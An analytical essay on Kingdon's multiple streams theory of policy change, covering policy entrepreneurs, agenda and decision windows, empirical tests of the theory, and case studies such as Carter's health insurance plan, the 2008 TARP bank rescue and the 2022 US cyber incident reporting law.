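An open policy window gets officials to consider a proposal, but someone still has to persuade them that it addresses the problem they are worried about. After that, someone has to win the votes to pass it. Kingdon wrote mainly about persuading officials, and later scholars extended his theory to winning votes.

### What policy entrepreneurs do

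In Kingdon's theory, policy entrepreneurs do the coupling. They describe a problem so that their proposal looks like the answer, find a sponsor with the authority to advance the proposal, and judge when to push for it.

Kingdon's account of federal money for urban buses and trains shows how supporters can attach the same proposal to different problems. They first presented public transport as a cure for traffic jams, then as a way to clean the air when pollution became the bigger worry, and then as a way to save oil when fuel ran short in the 1970s. Each problem had other possible solutions, such as building more roads to reduce traffic or encouraging smaller cars to save oil, so supporters had to make a new case for public transport each time.

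Most policy entrepreneurs can't introduce a bill or put an item in a budget, so they need sponsors who can. Ellwood, for example, needed Nixon's officials to take up prepaid group practice. A lukewarm legislator who chairs the relevant committee may be more useful than an enthusiastic one who isn't on it.

Timing is harder to plan. An advocate who asks for a vote before legislators care about the problem may lose, and opponents can then say for years that the legislature has already rejected the idea. But if the advocate waits for more support, attention may shift to other problems.

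### Starting from the problem or from the solution

Scholars call coupling consequential when officials start with a problem and look for a solution, as they do in a problem window, and doctrinal when officials start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to, as election winners do in a political window.

Bandau (2021), in *Self-Inflicted Policy Traps and the Politics of Squaring the Circle*, divides the second kind of coupling by motive. He reserves "doctrinal coupling" for politicians who push a proposal out of conviction and adds "electoral coupling" for those who want to win votes. Either motive can help a bad proposal advance. Specialists normally drop an unworkable or illegal idea because it fails the survival criteria, but a party leader who has promised it to voters may overrule them.

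People with a ready-made proposal nearly always start from a solution, because they wrote the proposal before they knew which crisis would come. When a crisis comes, they have to check whether the proposal would have helped.

### Cairney's three habits

*Relational coupling of multiple streams* (2022) treats coupling as central to the theory but notes that scholars have studied it less than windows and entrepreneurs. Much of the practical advice comes from case studies. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2018) draws on many of them and concludes that successful entrepreneurs tell a good story about a problem, have a feasible solution ready before people pay attention to the problem, and adapt their strategy to the window.

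The first habit depends on the difference between uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, and ambiguity, which means that people can reasonably see the same problem in several ways. More evidence can reduce uncertainty, but it can't settle whether smoking is mainly a matter of health, personal freedom or tax revenue. Tobacco campaigners had strong evidence that smoking was harmful and still had to win the argument over how to see it. They talked about harm to children, calculated the economic costs, set a right to clean air against the right to smoke, and called smoking an epidemic. Cairney thinks policymakers start asking for evidence after they accept a description of the problem, and may not read evidence sent earlier.

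The second habit is Kingdon's point about having alternatives ready, but Cairney adds that advocates can save time by importing a solution that people in other countries have already argued over and revised. This does not guarantee results. Most countries agreed to the same package of tobacco controls in a World Health Organization convention, but few had political conditions that suited it, and they have implemented it very unevenly.

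Adapting to the window can mean taking a proposal to a different institution. In Scotland, supporters of a ban on smoking in public places presented it as a public health measure, which made it a matter for the Scottish Parliament. As a health and safety measure, it would have belonged to Westminster. Cairney first thought this might be one of many such moves, but he didn't see another in the next ten years.

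This advice is sensible, but it describes people who succeeded. Many unsuccessful campaigners also tell good stories and have plans ready, so we can't tell from the winners alone how much those habits helped.

### Large and small political systems

Cairney thinks that the image of policy entrepreneurs as surfers waiting for a wave suits large political systems, but that in small ones they can be more like Poseidon, the Greek god who moves the sea.

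In a smaller setting than Washington, the same few people may define the problem, write the proposal and make the decision. Cairney cites a study of Texas school policy by Robinson and Eller, who found key people active in all three streams. He also cites the London congestion charge, a fee for driving in the city centre. The mayor was both its advocate and the person who had to be convinced.

Cairney calls this research patchy and its cases hard to compare. But if his conclusion is right, one determined person proposing a rule for testing AI models would have a better chance in a small state's legislature than in Congress, though the resulting law would apply to far fewer people.

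### Entrepreneurs and school choice

School choice lets parents pick a school instead of accepting the one assigned to their address. Mintrom (1997), in *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation*, tracked the idea through the legislatures of the 48 contiguous US states from 1987 to 1992. He surveyed each state's education policy elite by mail and identified policy entrepreneurs in 26 states who advocated school choice.

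He then used event history analysis, a method for studying whether and when something happens. For each state and year, he estimated the probability that the legislature would approve school choice, given that it had not done so before. If *T* is the year of approval and *t* is the year being studied, this is *P*(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*). A state drops out of the data after it approves the idea. He could then test whether the probability was higher where an entrepreneur was active, after allowing for other differences between states.

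Mintrom ran this analysis for both legislative consideration and approval. The presence and actions of entrepreneurs significantly raised the probability of each after he controlled for rival explanations. In a follow-up, *Policy Networks and Innovation Diffusion*, Mintrom and Vergari (1998) found that entrepreneurs more involved in policy networks were more likely to achieve their legislative goals.

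These results are stronger evidence than a list of successful campaigns, because they include states where nobody promoted school choice and states where it failed. But Wikisum's *Mintrom*, an anonymous set of graduate-student notes, raises two fair objections. Entrepreneurs may appear where the government already seems receptive, in which case they are partly a result of a proposal's good prospects. Survey respondents also remember winners better than losers, so an official in a state where school choice failed might have forgotten that anyone promoted it. Both problems would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they were.

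The study also compares states with and without an active advocate. It can't separate the value of a prepared bill from the value of an energetic advocate.

### The agenda window and the decision window

A legislature can consider school choice without approving it, and Kingdon didn't try to explain approval. *Moving Policy Theory Forward* (Howlett, McConnell and Perl, 2016) argues that his three streams can't simply be extended to later stages, where people such as programme administrators also play a central part. It proposes five streams instead.

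*Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) keeps the three streams and adds a second round of coupling. The first round, agenda coupling, takes place when an agenda window opens in the problem or politics stream. If it succeeds, a proposal reaches the decision agenda. According to Bandau's account of the theory, the politics stream is ready for agenda coupling once one key policymaker actively supports the idea.

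Once a worked-out proposal is on the decision agenda, it opens the decision window. This is an exception to the rule that nothing in the policy stream can open a window. Specialists still can't open the decision window by themselves, because the proposal has to get through the agenda window first. In the second round, at the decision window, supporters need a majority.

Different people usually lead this round. Herweg and colleagues developed their version of the theory for parliamentary systems, where parties connect the specialists to the politicians. A party's policy experts take part in the policy community and promote proposals within the party, and its leaders then try to get those proposals adopted. The leaders who assemble the votes are called political entrepreneurs and may be ministers, party whips or the prime minister.

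They can use concessions, package deals and manipulation. Suppose a minister wants compulsory inspections of chemical plants and has 45 votes in a parliament of 100, while a farmers' party has eight. As a concession, the minister could exempt fertiliser stores on farms. A package deal would keep the inspections unchanged but add money for rural buses. The minister could also manipulate the party, perhaps by exaggerating the chance that insurers will abandon farms if the bill fails.

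Any of these might win 53 votes, but each has a drawback. If fertiliser stores are the most dangerous sites, the concession ruins the bill. Bandau argues that a government with a badly worked-out proposal may need to keep its promise to voters, win a majority and produce something workable and legal, but be unable to do all three.

His example is the German road charge. In 2013 the Christian Social Union, a Bavarian party, campaigned to make foreign drivers pay to use German motorways and promised that German drivers would pay no more than before. Parliament approved a charge for everyone, along with a matching cut in vehicle tax for German owners to keep that promise. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled the scheme illegal because the tax cut, combined with the charge, discriminated against drivers from other member states.

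### Who can act in each window

Rules determine who has to agree to a proposal. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, argue that institutions shape every part of Kingdon's theory, including who can become a policy entrepreneur. Ministers have an advantage even in defining the problem when power is concentrated and few people can block a decision, but small groups can compete with them when power is divided. Officials have more influence when the civil service is centralised and well protected from electoral pressure.

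Informal rules matter too. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım suggest that policymakers in a liberal welfare state may welcome the pressures of globalisation, while those in a Scandinavian one may see them as a threat. A proposal that suits the first view may make little sense to people who hold the second.

In the American federal government, the formal rules give people quite different powers in the two windows.

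| Who | In an agenda window | In a decision window |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Can draw attention to a subject and endorse a proposal | Can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto |
| A committee chair | Can hold hearings | Can leave the bill off the committee's schedule |
| A chamber's majority leaders | Can call the subject a priority | Can decline to bring the bill to a vote |
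| Any 41 of the 100 senators | Can make speeches, like any other senator | Can stop most bills by refusing to end debate |
| Federal courts | Can create a problem by striking down an existing law | Can strike down the new law after enactment |

Many people can raise a subject, but a bill also needs the agreement of several people who can stop it. Political scientists call them "veto players". Bandau notes that, according to Tsebelis's theory, a majority gets harder to build as the number of veto players grows and as their views diverge. The same rules will apply to any federal AI bill in 2027.

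People who draft early can partly allow for this. They might write a bill so that it goes to a friendly committee, or leave out a clause over which the president has promised a veto. But the committee chair may retire or the president may lose an election before a window opens, and the draft may not suit their successors.

### National health insurance under Carter

In 1976 Jimmy Carter campaigned for president on a promise of comprehensive national health insurance for every American. He won, and after the election his fellow Democrats held 292 of the 435 seats in the House and 61 of the 100 in the Senate.

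Several plans for national health insurance were available. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative James Corman had a bill for a single public insurance programme. Senator Russell Long mainly wanted catastrophic coverage, which protects people against very large medical bills. The Nixon administration had left a plan to require employers to offer their workers insurance. Yet neither chamber of Congress held a floor vote on national health insurance during Carter's four years as president.

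The trouble for national health insurance began with how the problem was described. Carter's administration decided to deal with rising hospital charges first, and in 1977 it sent Congress a bill to limit them. National health insurance looks like a good answer to people going without care, but it can also look like a way to make medical spending rise even faster. As inflation worsened, that concern became harder to dismiss.

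In July 1978 Carter set out principles for a health insurance plan that would take effect in stages, with the later ones depending on the economy. Kennedy and the trade unions wanted one law that committed the government to full coverage, and they broke with him. The next year Kennedy introduced a new plan for universal coverage through private insurers. Carter proposed his own, which would start with catastrophic coverage and some expansion of public insurance for the poor. Long, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, still preferred a narrower bill. In November Kennedy announced that he would challenge Carter for the Democratic nomination.

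Decision coupling was the step that failed, because nobody assembled a majority for any one plan. The Democrats' 292 House members and 61 senators included conservatives who didn't want a large new programme and liberals who wouldn't settle for a small one. Carter lost the support of Kennedy and the unions when he gave way to worries about cost, but siding with Kennedy would probably have lost him the support of Long, whose committee controlled the bill in the Senate.

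On a strict reading of the theory, agenda coupling was also slow. Carter didn't send Congress a plan until June 1979, so for more than two years he had a commitment without a worked-out proposal of his own. But specialists had been writing and revising health insurance plans for years. His officials could have adapted one much sooner if his allies had agreed on what they wanted, but they didn't agree, and another ready-made plan would have added to their disagreement.

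Perhaps no plan could have passed. Catastrophic coverage may have had the best chance, since Carter and Long both supported some version of it. But many advocates of full coverage opposed passing it on its own because they feared that once Congress had protected middle-class families from ruinous bills, it would lose interest in insuring everyone else.

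## How well the theory has held up in tests

Anyone who knows that Carter's health plan failed can easily use Kingdon's theory to explain why, by looking for the stream that wasn't ready. To test the theory, researchers have to decide in advance what they would expect to see if it were wrong. Paul Sabatier, who edited a standard collection of policy theories, complained in 2007 that Kingdon's was hard to falsify because it had no explicit hypotheses and its terms were too fluid. Other scholars have since written hypotheses for it, but few have tested the main one.

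### The core hypothesis

Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, reduce the theory to one testable claim, that agenda change becomes more likely when a policy window is open, all three streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur is promoting the change. This claim is about what officials pay attention to, and scholars have written separate hypotheses for later stages, such as the passage of a law.

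Let *A* stand for agenda change, *W* for an open window, *R* for ready streams and *E* for an active entrepreneur. The hypothesis is then:

*P*(*A* | *W*, *R*, *E*) > *P*(*A* | at least one of *W*, *R* and *E* is missing)

A result can satisfy this inequality without showing that the conditions work together. Suppose the streams are ready throughout, and a subject reaches the agenda in 5% of years with neither a window nor an entrepreneur and in 10% of years with only one of them. If the figure is 15% with both, each adds five points and having them together adds nothing more. If it is 40%, having them together adds another 25 points. Both results satisfy the inequality, but only the second supports Kingdon's idea that success depends on bringing the conditions together.

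The hypothesis is about probability, so no single case can refute it. The evidence against it would be that subjects reached the agenda just as often when a stream wasn't ready, or when nobody was promoting them. To find such evidence, researchers have to study windows that opened and led to nothing.

### How researchers measure the terms

Kingdon's metaphors make the theory difficult to test. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2013) argue that the metaphors obscure the results of research that uses them. The table summarises the measures that Herweg and colleagues recommend.

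| Term | Evidence to look for | When the condition is met |
|---|---|---|
| Problem stream | A worsening indicator, a focusing event or feedback on a programme, plus speeches, interviews or memoirs that show officials were worried | Somebody has persuaded policymakers that the condition is a problem |
| Policy stream | Proposals in reports, hearings and bills, and specialists' reactions to them | At least one proposal meets the survival criteria |
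| Politics stream | The parties in power, interest groups' positions, and what politicians think the public wants | A key policymaker supports the proposal and is willing to seek a majority for it |
| Policy window | A new government or minister, a change in the national mood, or a problem that policymakers consider important | Any one of these occurs |
| Policy entrepreneur | Speeches, papers, meetings and draft bills | Somebody is investing time, money or reputation in the proposal |

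Some of this evidence is easy to collect. Cook and Rinfret, for instance, identified Lisa Jackson, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as a policy entrepreneur partly by counting her speeches on climate change, which far outnumbered those of her predecessors.

The national mood is harder to measure because politicians can be wrong about what the public thinks. In a study of German labour market reforms, Zohlnhöfer used memoirs and other sources to show that key politicians had misjudged the mood. An opinion poll of voters would not have captured the belief that these politicians were acting on. Herweg and colleagues still accept polls as a practical substitute, since politicians now commission and use them.

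A more serious problem is that some of the measures overlap with the result they are supposed to explain. The politics stream counts as ready when, for example, a minister is actively supporting a proposal, but that support is already the kind of attention that puts a subject on the agenda. A researcher could find that the politics stream was ready every time the agenda changed and learn very little from it. The problem stream and the problem window also overlap, because the same disaster can be evidence for both.

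Researchers also have no agreed way to measure coupling. Gladwin and colleagues studied why schools in Alberta, Canada, adopted daily physical activity but the province did not support schemes to get children walking to school. They described the streams in detail but covered the coupling in one sentence, about a physician who believed in exercise and became the minister responsible for schools.

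### What the reviews of the literature found

In *A River Runs Through It*, Jones and colleagues (2016) found that only 311 of the 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the theory were articles that applied it. These covered 65 countries and 22 policy areas, but 88% were qualitative and only 34% discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, the window and the entrepreneur). Just 39 had clearly stated hypotheses.

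Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, looked more closely at 41 studies. They took most of them from a list that Zahariadis, one of the theory's main developers, had compiled to show its promise, so the sample was favourable to the theory. Three of the 41 tested hypotheses. These were Howlett's count of subjects raised in the Canadian parliament, Robinson and Eller's study of Texas schools, and a study of the European Union's economic agenda. The three studies asked different questions and used different methods, so their results can't be combined.

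Fifteen studies, the largest group, adapted the theory to a new setting. Another five changed it so much that Cairney and Jones found their versions hard to compare with the original. Researchers find the theory easy to take up because they can produce a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters.

Other policy theories have similar trouble. A review of 80 studies using the advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy through long-lasting alliances of people with shared beliefs, found that 55% did not explicitly test any of its hypotheses. Scholars of punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly, have done better. They built a shared database and a codebook, and found the same basic pattern of budget changes in the United States and seven other countries. Kingdon published new editions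 of his book but never organised a similar research programme.

In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis extended the review to 2014–2022. They found 334 more articles applying the theory, across 66 countries, and the number published each year rose from 19 to 59. Health and governance were the most common subjects, and only 12 of the articles dealt with technology. The count includes only articles that stated in the abstract that they used the theory, so it probably misses some.

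The two reviews together found 645 applications of the theory. That many studies can show that scholars find it useful for describing events, but most were not designed to test whether it is true.

The 2024 work by DeLeo and colleagues is also a guide to doing such studies properly. In the same year, Zohlnhöfer and Herweg argued in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that some of the old criticisms no longer apply, because researchers now have hypotheses, clearer definitions and good examples. They admit that some researchers will still use the theory carelessly. Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, thinks calls for more rigour will appeal to a small core of specialists but not to the many more people who use the theory. If most of those people have read only Kingdon, as he suspects, better guidance may not improve the average study much.

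### Tests with larger samples

*Of barriers to entry for medium and large n multiple streams applications* (Engler and Herweg, 2019) discusses the shortage of tests on larger samples and the barriers that researchers face. One difficulty is the number of cases needed. Three streams, a window and an entrepreneur make five conditions, and if each is either present or absent, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible combinations. A researcher would want several cases of each, but some combinations hardly ever occur. Measuring the conditions also takes a lot of work. A researcher can read memoirs to learn what politicians believed about one reform, but not about 500. Most quantitative studies therefore test only part of the theory.

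Travis and Zahariadis (2002), in *A Multiple Streams Model of U.S. Foreign Aid Policy*, used trade ties, socialist orientation, human needs and the political ideologies of those in power to explain how the United States allocates foreign aid. They measured the politics stream by the president's party and the Senate majority party, and expected Democrats to be more willing to spend. Their model was interactive, so the effect of one factor could depend on another. For example, human need might count for more under one party than under the other.

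In *Problems, Politics, and Policy Streams*, Travis (2010) later found a pattern of this kind in American aid to Africa between 1982 and 2003, with policymakers weighing external factors differently in decisions on economic assistance when party control of the presidency and Congress changed.

This is evidence that problems and politics work in combination, an important part of Kingdon's account. But party control and the needs of other countries don't show whether an entrepreneur was promoting a particular proposal. The American government also decides on aid every year, so there is always a routine window, and we can't compare years with and without one. And these studies measure how aid was allocated, whereas the core hypothesis is about which subjects get attention.

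*Does Data Drive Policymaking?* (DeLeo and Duarte, 2022) examined the relationship between indicators and agenda setting. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg consider it a convincing example of how to test one aspect of the theory quantitatively. But indicators are only one of the ways a condition can come to officials' attention. A strong link between a rising death rate and the number of hearings on it, for example, would support Kingdon's account of the problem stream, but it wouldn't show whether the death rate has more effect when specialists have a proposal ready.

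In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*, Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues came closer to studying the conditions together. They used evaluations of attempts by the international charity Oxfam and its local partners to influence policy in 20 countries between 2003 and 2017. Oxfam had selected projects for evaluation at random, so the sample included failures. Of 15 attempts to change policy, eight succeeded.

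They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly go with an outcome. They scored each case between 0 and 1 on five conditions:

- The campaigners made use of a policy window.
- They worked with officials or politicians, which the study calls an insider strategy.
- They put public pressure on the government, for example through protests, which it calls an outsider strategy.
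- They targeted more than one level of government.
- Oxfam played a prominent part, instead of leaving most of the work to its local partners.

Every campaign that changed policy used at least some insider strategy, but an insider strategy was not enough by itself. The analysis found two combinations that led to policy change. In one, local campaigners with access to insiders used a window at several levels of government. In Bolivia, for instance, a local foundation used its own personal connections, including one with the Archbishop of La Paz, and the new constitution of 2009 to push for a law on social auditing. In the other, local campaigners led the effort and used insider and outsider strategies together. Each combination rests on only two cases, and together they account for a little over half of the successful policy change.

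Shephard and colleagues also looked at 22 attempts to give citizens and their organisations more say in policy, 15 of which succeeded. They found four combinations of conditions that worked, two of which did not require a policy window.

These results support Kingdon's general idea that several things have to come together, but they only loosely test his particular list. None of the five conditions covers whether a worked-out proposal was available. Every case involved Oxfam and its partners, so the study can't show what happens when there is no policy entrepreneur. With 15 cases and 32 possible combinations of conditions, at least 17 combinations had no cases. Shephard and colleagues say they set out to refine the theory's concepts, not to test it.

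The evidence is better for individual parts of Kingdon's theory than for the theory as a whole. Work by Howlett and by Birkland supports some of Kingdon's claims about windows, and Mintrom's study of school choice supports his claims about entrepreneurs, but none of this work shows that the conditions have a joint effect.

### Whether the streams are independent

Mucciaroni and other critics doubt that problems, proposals and politics develop separately. Robinson and Eller found that the same people were active in several streams of Texas school policy, but this is weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, because Kingdon expected that kind of overlap. A doctor can campaign about lead poisoning and also work on a plan to replace lead pipes, and the two efforts may still proceed at quite different speeds.

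Evidence that events in one stream regularly caused events in another would be more damaging to the theory. For example, cheap replacement pipes might lead officials to treat lead as a problem for the first time, because they could now do something about it. Cairney and Zahariadis suggested that attention to a problem can depend on having a solution. In some of the Oxfam cases, campaigners helped to create the window they then used, although Kingdon's theory expects advocates to wait for one to open.

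Defenders can reply that Kingdon's theory needs the streams to be only relatively independent. An upcoming election doesn't make specialists finish a plan, and disasters happen whether or not a plan is ready. This seems right, and assuming independence helps researchers avoid treating every proposal as a response to a problem. But the more the streams influence one another, the less policy change depends on lucky timing. Supporters of a proposal could then do more than prepare and wait, because developing it might also draw attention to the problem.

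### Hindsight and successful cases

Critics have also compared the policy window to a *deus ex machina*, the god who arrives at the end of a play to rescue the plot. A researcher who starts with a new law can nearly always find an election, scandal or accident shortly before it and call that the window. The researcher may never look at similar events in years when nothing changed.

The remedy is to list the possible windows first and then see what happened in each. Zahariadis did this in a 1996 study of the 1993 privatisation of British Rail, examining four political windows and two problem windows from 1974 onwards. He compared the failed couplings with the successful one and found that the position and strategy of the policy entrepreneurs mattered a lot. Coupling also worked differently in the two kinds of window.

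Such a list is easy to make for elections. Problem windows are harder to list because, on Herweg and colleagues' definition, policymakers must also think the problem matters. If an accident leads to nothing, a defender of the theory can say that no window opened. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance what would show that policymakers were concerned, such as a belief that the problem threatened their re-election, and looking for it before checking whether the agenda changed.

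Studying only successful proposals causes a related problem. If every enacted law had an energetic advocate, that could mean advocates are essential, or that nearly every proposal has one, including those that fail. Kingdon's own case studies included proposals that stalled, but many later researchers have been less careful. Herweg and colleagues found only a few studies of agendas that stayed the same. In one, Venters and colleagues examined a national sales tax to fund education that was considered under Nixon, and concluded that the politics stream had kept it off the agenda.

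More studies that include failures would help, but researchers can explain a failure after the fact as easily as a success. A failed case tests the theory only if the researcher judges the streams by the same standard as in successful cases. If the national mood is judged "ready" with 55% support in a case that succeeded and "not ready" with 55% in one that failed, including the failure adds nothing to the test.

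### Use outside the United States

Much of the later research has applied the theory outside American federal politics. In the version for parliamentary systems, parties matter more in the politics stream than the national mood or interest groups.

The theory needs further changes to apply to the European Union. It isn't clear whether researchers should look for one European mood or 27 national ones. Cairney and Jones describe studies that found people in the EU may be uncertain about who is responsible for an issue as well as how to understand it. This uncertainty gives advocates a chance to present a proposal so that it goes to a sympathetic department. Several of the studies they reviewed also found that solutions came from outside the political system being studied. Kingdon, who studied a large country with its own specialists, largely left out this possibility.

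Zohlnhöfer and Herweg expect the theory to work in autocracies with somewhat larger changes. An autocratic government is likely to respond to problems more selectively than a democratic one, unless the ruler's survival is at stake. Specialists mainly have to consider whether the current leader would approve of a proposal. The leader also usually dominates the politics stream, though interest groups and the national mood can occasionally matter.

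There is still little evidence from countries outside the West. Cairney and Jones found three studies in their sample that exposed limits to the theory there. One was Zhu's Chinese case, in which an infeasible proposal did well, and the other two described streams that failed to couple in India and Burkina Faso. Those failures don't contradict the theory, since it predicts that most proposals will fail. Zhu's study is harder to reconcile with the theory, but it covers only one case.

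Adapting the theory to so many places has made it harder to test. If the politics stream can be the public mood in Washington, party leaders in Berlin or one man's approval in an autocracy, the claim that politics has to be favourable becomes nearly impossible to refute. A review of research on the EU found that every study had defined the politics stream differently. The adaptations are more useful when they make a definite prediction. For instance, the version for autocracies implies that a proposal specialists expect the leader to reject should rarely get far, even if it is cheap, workable and popular, and researchers could test this.

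### Change without softening up

Punctuated equilibrium theory casts doubt on how much preparation a proposal needs. Its founders, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, agree with Kingdon that policymakers can attend to only a few subjects at once. But they found that a burst of attention can move a subject to a different institution, one less committed to the current policy, where a radical proposal needs much less softening up.

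Peter Hall's work on the largest kind of policy change, which is rare, supports the same conclusion. In the cases he described, people with different beliefs replaced those in charge, so nobody had to change the minds of the people who left. Cairney and Jones think Kingdon's theory and punctuated equilibrium can both be used to interpret the same events.

They give different advice, though. Suppose campaigners want to restrict a pesticide. Persuading an agriculture committee that has defended it for decades might take years of papers, hearings and compromises. If an accident brings the subject before an environment committee whose members never liked the pesticide, the campaigners may need little more than a clear proposal, and the compromises they made to satisfy the first committee may have weakened that proposal needlessly.

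## Whether having a proposal ready changes what is enacted

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for preparing proposals early in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay on how policy gets made in Washington, quotes this and endorses it at "about 90% strength".

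Friedman's view is narrower than Kingdon's, because Kingdon thought elections could open windows too. It is also hard to disagree with, since no legislature can pass an idea that nobody has had. To be testable, it has to claim that if the same window had opened and nobody had prepared a proposal, a different law would have passed, or none. An old document that resembles the new law doesn't prove this, because officials might have written much the same thing in a week, or somebody else might have given them something similar.

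gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post written for AI safety advocates, claims that existing proposals, relationships and trusted people determine the content of crisis laws "almost entirely". The post cites the 2008 bank rescue, a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and the USA PATRIOT Act. A fourth popular example is a 2016 treaty amendment on coolant gases.

### The 2008 bank rescue

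In February 2008 the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, asked his staff to work out with the Federal Reserve what the government could do if the banks got into deeper trouble. Swagel (2009), then a senior Treasury economist, wrote a memo on this with his colleague Neel Kashkari, and they revised it more than a dozen times in March and April. It listed four options:

- Buy the banks' bad mortgage assets.
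- Insure those assets.
- Buy stakes in the banks themselves.
- Refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

The plan called for a $500 billion fund and was named "break the glass", after fire alarms used only in an emergency. According to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*, Paulson took the people who wrote it to show it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, in April. The Treasury didn't ask Congress for the money. Swagel thought approval was unimaginable while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018) recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that the Treasury also worried that a refusal by Congress might set off the collapse it feared. So the Treasury had a plan ready, but nobody had softened up the legislators who would have to vote for it.

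The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Treasury staff spent the night of the 17th going through options with the Federal Reserve, and on the 20th the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill, asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets.

gabsherm writes that the Treasury had drafted those three pages months before the crisis, but the records point the other way. Swagel describes the spring memo as a list of options, and a list of options is not a bill. The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) covers only mortgages issued on or before 17 September 2008, two days after Lehman failed. It also asks for a national debt limit of $11.315 trillion, exactly $700 billion above the limit Congress had set at the end of July. Someone could have typed new figures into an older text, but Swagel doesn't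 mention one. Most likely the Treasury had the idea in spring and wrote the bill in a few days in September.

The text only partly set the terms of the rescue. Swagel says its core, a broad power to buy $700 billion of assets, survived. But the Treasury had also wanted to stop courts from reviewing its decisions, and JURIST's *US House rejects financial rescue bill with judicial review provision* (2008) shows that Congress had reversed this by the first vote, on 29 September. Legislators also released the money in stages, put modest limits on executives' pay, and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The House rejected the bill anyway, by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 fell almost 9% that day, and on 3 October the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171.

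The most important change was to the definition of a "troubled asset". The final act let the Treasury buy any financial instrument if it decided, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the purchase was necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues, who were working on the rescue at the Treasury, had doubted from the start that buying mortgage assets would be enough. After the act passed, they concluded that it would also be too slow, because there were more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage-backed security to price and the Treasury's advisers didn't expect even test auctions before December. So they designed a programme in which the government bought preferred shares in banks instead, and presented it to the banks ten days after the vote.

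The Congressional Budget Office (2024) published the final accounts, rounded to the nearest billion dollars.

| Use of the money | Paid out | Final result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Support for banks and the insurer AIG | $313 billion | Gain of $9 billion |
| Car industry | $80 billion | Cost of $12 billion |
| Help for homeowners with mortgages | $31 billion | Cost of $31 billion |
| Investment partnerships, mostly to buy mortgage securities | $19 billion | Gain of $3 billion |
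| Total | $444 billion | Cost of $31 billion |

The partnerships came closest to the plan that Paulson had taken to Congress, and they received about 4% of the money.

The memo probably saved the Treasury some time, and it meant that officials had considered buying stakes in banks before they needed to. But other people could have supplied both ideas. Swagel says that people in the markets kept telling the Treasury to buy the bad assets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics* mentions economists who preferred to put capital into banks directly. Congress heard little from them. *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* (Calomiris and Khan, 2015) reports that the hearings were confined to Paulson's proposal and that Congress invited no independent witnesses with other views. The Treasury's position in government seems to have mattered more than having a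 proposal ready early.

The same crisis offers a better example of readiness. The Bush administration had long wanted stronger powers for the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that guaranteed American mortgages. When their shares slumped in July 2008, Paulson asked Congress for those powers along with emergency money, and Congress passed both within 17 days. Without the older proposals, it might well have passed only the money. The regulator used its new powers to take control of both companies on 7 September.

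In October 2007, Treasury economists also proposed that the government share the cost when lenders cut the interest rates of struggling homeowners. The lender would pay for the first 0.5 percentage points, and the government would pay half the cost of any further cut, up to 4.5 points in all. Bush administration officials didn't want to spend public money on what looked like a bailout of irresponsible borrowers. According to Swagel, the Obama administration adopted the idea in 2009.

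### Reporting cyberattacks

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in its 2019 defence act and asked it how to protect the United States from serious cyberattacks. The commission reported in March 2020 with 82 recommendations. Four months later its staff turned many of them into bills, 54 of which are in the commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020). The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* notes that one proposal dealt with incident reporting for critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and power grids.

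In December 2020 the public learned that Russian hackers had got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which shut down and left drivers on the East Coast queuing for petrol. President Biden ordered federal contractors to report attacks, but as the Heritage Foundation points out, the Colonial attack didn't involve a federal contractor, so making companies like Colonial report attacks required a law. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022.

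The act kept the commission's main idea, that companies running critical infrastructure must tell the government when they are hacked. The details came out of several competing bills in 2021. One gave companies 24 hours to report, and others gave them 72. Congress settled on 72 hours for an attack and 24 for a ransom payment, and let the government's cybersecurity agency decide which companies the law would cover.

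Others could have supplied the basic idea, since every American state already required companies to tell people when hackers had stolen their personal data, and the European Union had adopted a reporting rule for essential services in 2016. The commission's main advantage was probably its membership. Its chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were serving members of Congress who could introduce its bills and argue for them with colleagues.

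Many of the commission's other ideas were adopted without a crisis. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that presidential directives and the annual defence bill had become major routes for adopting them. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so anyone with a finished clause and an ally on the right committee can try to add it each year.

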